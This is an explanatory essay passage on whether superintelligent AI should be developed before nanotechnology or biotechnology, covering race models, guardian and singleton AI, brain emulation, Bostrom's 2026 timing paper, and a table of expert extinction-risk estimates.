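*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) questions the assumption that somebody will build superintelligence sooner or later. In its model of two rival countries, the best policy for each is to pause if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Such a pause requires governments to believe the risk is high, and they currently disagree about it.

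### Whether a safe AI would be a guardian

Building a safe superintelligence would not by itself remove the danger from other technologies. To stop every small group that might make a virus or an assembler, it would need to monitor laboratories all over the world and have the power to intervene. Bostrom's strongest claims in *Superintelligence* are about an AI that becomes a *singleton*, his term for a single decision-making body with no rival in the world. Most governments would presumably resist giving an AI that position.

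If several countries each had an obedient superintelligence, they might use these systems to design weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that very rapid AI progress would bring. AI would then arrive first, but it would bring nanotechnology with it, perhaps before anyone had worked out a defence.

The safety of the AI also depends on how much power it has. A guardian able to overrule every government would do far more damage if its makers got its goals slightly wrong, or if they built it to serve only themselves, which Bostrom also counted as a failure. Drexler's AI services, with no single agent in charge, might be safer but would make worse guardians. If their risk was 10% instead of 20%, and they did nothing to reduce the 10% risk from nanotechnology, people would have a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of surviving,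 slightly better than with the guardian.

AI services would probably reduce the other risk somewhat. They could help to develop vaccines, detect outbreaks and check orders for synthetic DNA, none of which requires putting an AI in charge. If they halved the other risk, the chance of survival would be 85.5%. It is therefore more plausible that AI could protect humanity than that it should be put in charge, though people often argue for the two together.

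### Whether biotechnology or nanotechnology could make AI safer

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both saw an exception to the claim that other technologies can't help with AI. If biologists could make people more intelligent, those people might be better at making AI safe.

Smarter researchers would also build AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Bostrom still thought enhancement would probably help. Learning to control a superintelligence depends heavily on foresight and theory, because people may not get a second try, whereas AI developers can make a lot of progress by trial and error. Extra intelligence should therefore speed up work on control more than it speeds up work on AI.

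Yudkowsky agreed that enhanced people would make the problem easier, but he expected them to arrive too late. Regulators might not approve the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn a field. He also worried that a greatly enhanced person might build a dangerous AI.

Later evidence supports his doubts about timing. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos, using the genetic predictors then available, would raise the child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictors would increase that gain, but a child conceived in 2026 is unlikely to begin a research career before 2050.

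Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests a way for nanotechnology to help. He discusses whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run it as a program. Much of the brain's processing happens inside its cells, so he thinks scientists would probably need nanoscale probes to record it. These probes would be far simpler than assemblers.

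An emulated person would start with human values, and developers could choose people who were unusually able and ethical. Running at a thousand times human speed, a figure Eth takes from Hanson, emulated people would do nearly three years of thinking in a day and could use that time to work out how to build a more powerful AI safely. If emulation carried a 5% risk but reduced the later AI risk from 20% to 10%, the chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, compared with 80% for AI alone.

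This plan could go wrong in two obvious ways. First, brain research might produce *neuromorphic* AI before emulation. Such AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's values, and Bostrom thinks it is probably less safe than AI designed from scratch. Eth argues that better probes would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. Second, Eth accepts that companies might choose people to emulate for their profitability instead of their ethics.

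Brain emulation is a long way off. In 2024 scientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram does not show what happens inside each one.

### Bostrom's later view of timing

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of when to build superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time considering only the interests of people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within a century without a major medical advance, so he compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition.

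In Bostrom's simplest model, superintelligence would increase people's life expectancy even if it had up to a 97% chance of killing everyone. The figure is so high because the model assumes that superintelligence could make lives enormously longer. For example, someone who could expect 40 more years without it and 1,400 with it would break even at about that level of risk. Bostrom does not say that such a risk would be acceptable, and his more complicated models also account for factors such as the diminishing value of extra years and progress in safety. In those models, the best course under many assumptions is to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before using it fully.

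This conclusion is separate from his 2003 argument, which was about reducing the chance that humanity is destroyed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves that aim for later work. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not endorse its point of view all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström was still alarmed. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

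*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that humanity might reasonably accept a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI, and that selfish people who value their own survival would accept more. Better safety techniques could then tempt such people to deploy it sooner, so these techniques would not always make humanity safer.

### How experts have ranked the risks

The case for AI first is strongest if the other technologies are about as dangerous as AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction before 2100, and the same for superintelligent AI.

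The two medians were equal only for extinction, at 5%. Participants gave nanotechnology weapons a 25% chance of killing at least a million people, compared with 10% for AI, and a 10% chance of killing at least a billion, compared with 5%. AI's 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction suggests many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered, and they advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

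The largest comparison since then is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. Extinction was defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. More recent large surveys have mostly covered AI alone. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. All the group figures in the table are medians.

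| Source | Who answered | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nanotechnology weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | No separate figure |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | Not asked |
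| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists in each field | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |

The estimate for AI is higher than the one for engineered pathogens in every row that includes both, but the rows do not form a trend. Ord's "existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction, since it includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable tyranny. In the tournament, AI specialists gave the 3% for AI and biology specialists gave the 1% for pathogens, so the difference may partly reflect how each group thinks. Nanotechnology is absent from the later surveys because researchers had stopped asking about it, so its absence does not imply a lower estimate.

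The wording of a question can also change the answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites one finding from the 2023 survey, that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share was as high as 51% on other versions of the question.

The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about the effects of human-level AI, assuming somebody builds it. People at conferences on general AI put the average chance of existential catastrophe at 24%, while the most cited AI researchers put it at 8%. The people at the Oxford conference had chosen to spend several days discussing global catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than most scientists.

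The results vary widely when these estimates replace the invented figures in the calculation. With the Oxford medians for AI and nanotechnology weapons, AI should come first unless arriving early would raise its risk from 5% to about 9.8%. With Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, the threshold is a rise from 10% to 13%. The superforecasters thought extinction from pathogens so unlikely that a rise in AI's risk from 0.38% to just over 0.39% would reverse the order.

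Even these limits are rough, because the forecasters had to make their own assumptions about which technology would come first. Someone who expected a friendly superintelligence in 2050 might rate the risk from nanotechnology as low because the AI would prevent the disaster. Someone else might give the same low figure because they thought assemblers would never work. Only the first forecast supports the argument for developing AI first, and the surveys do not separate the two.
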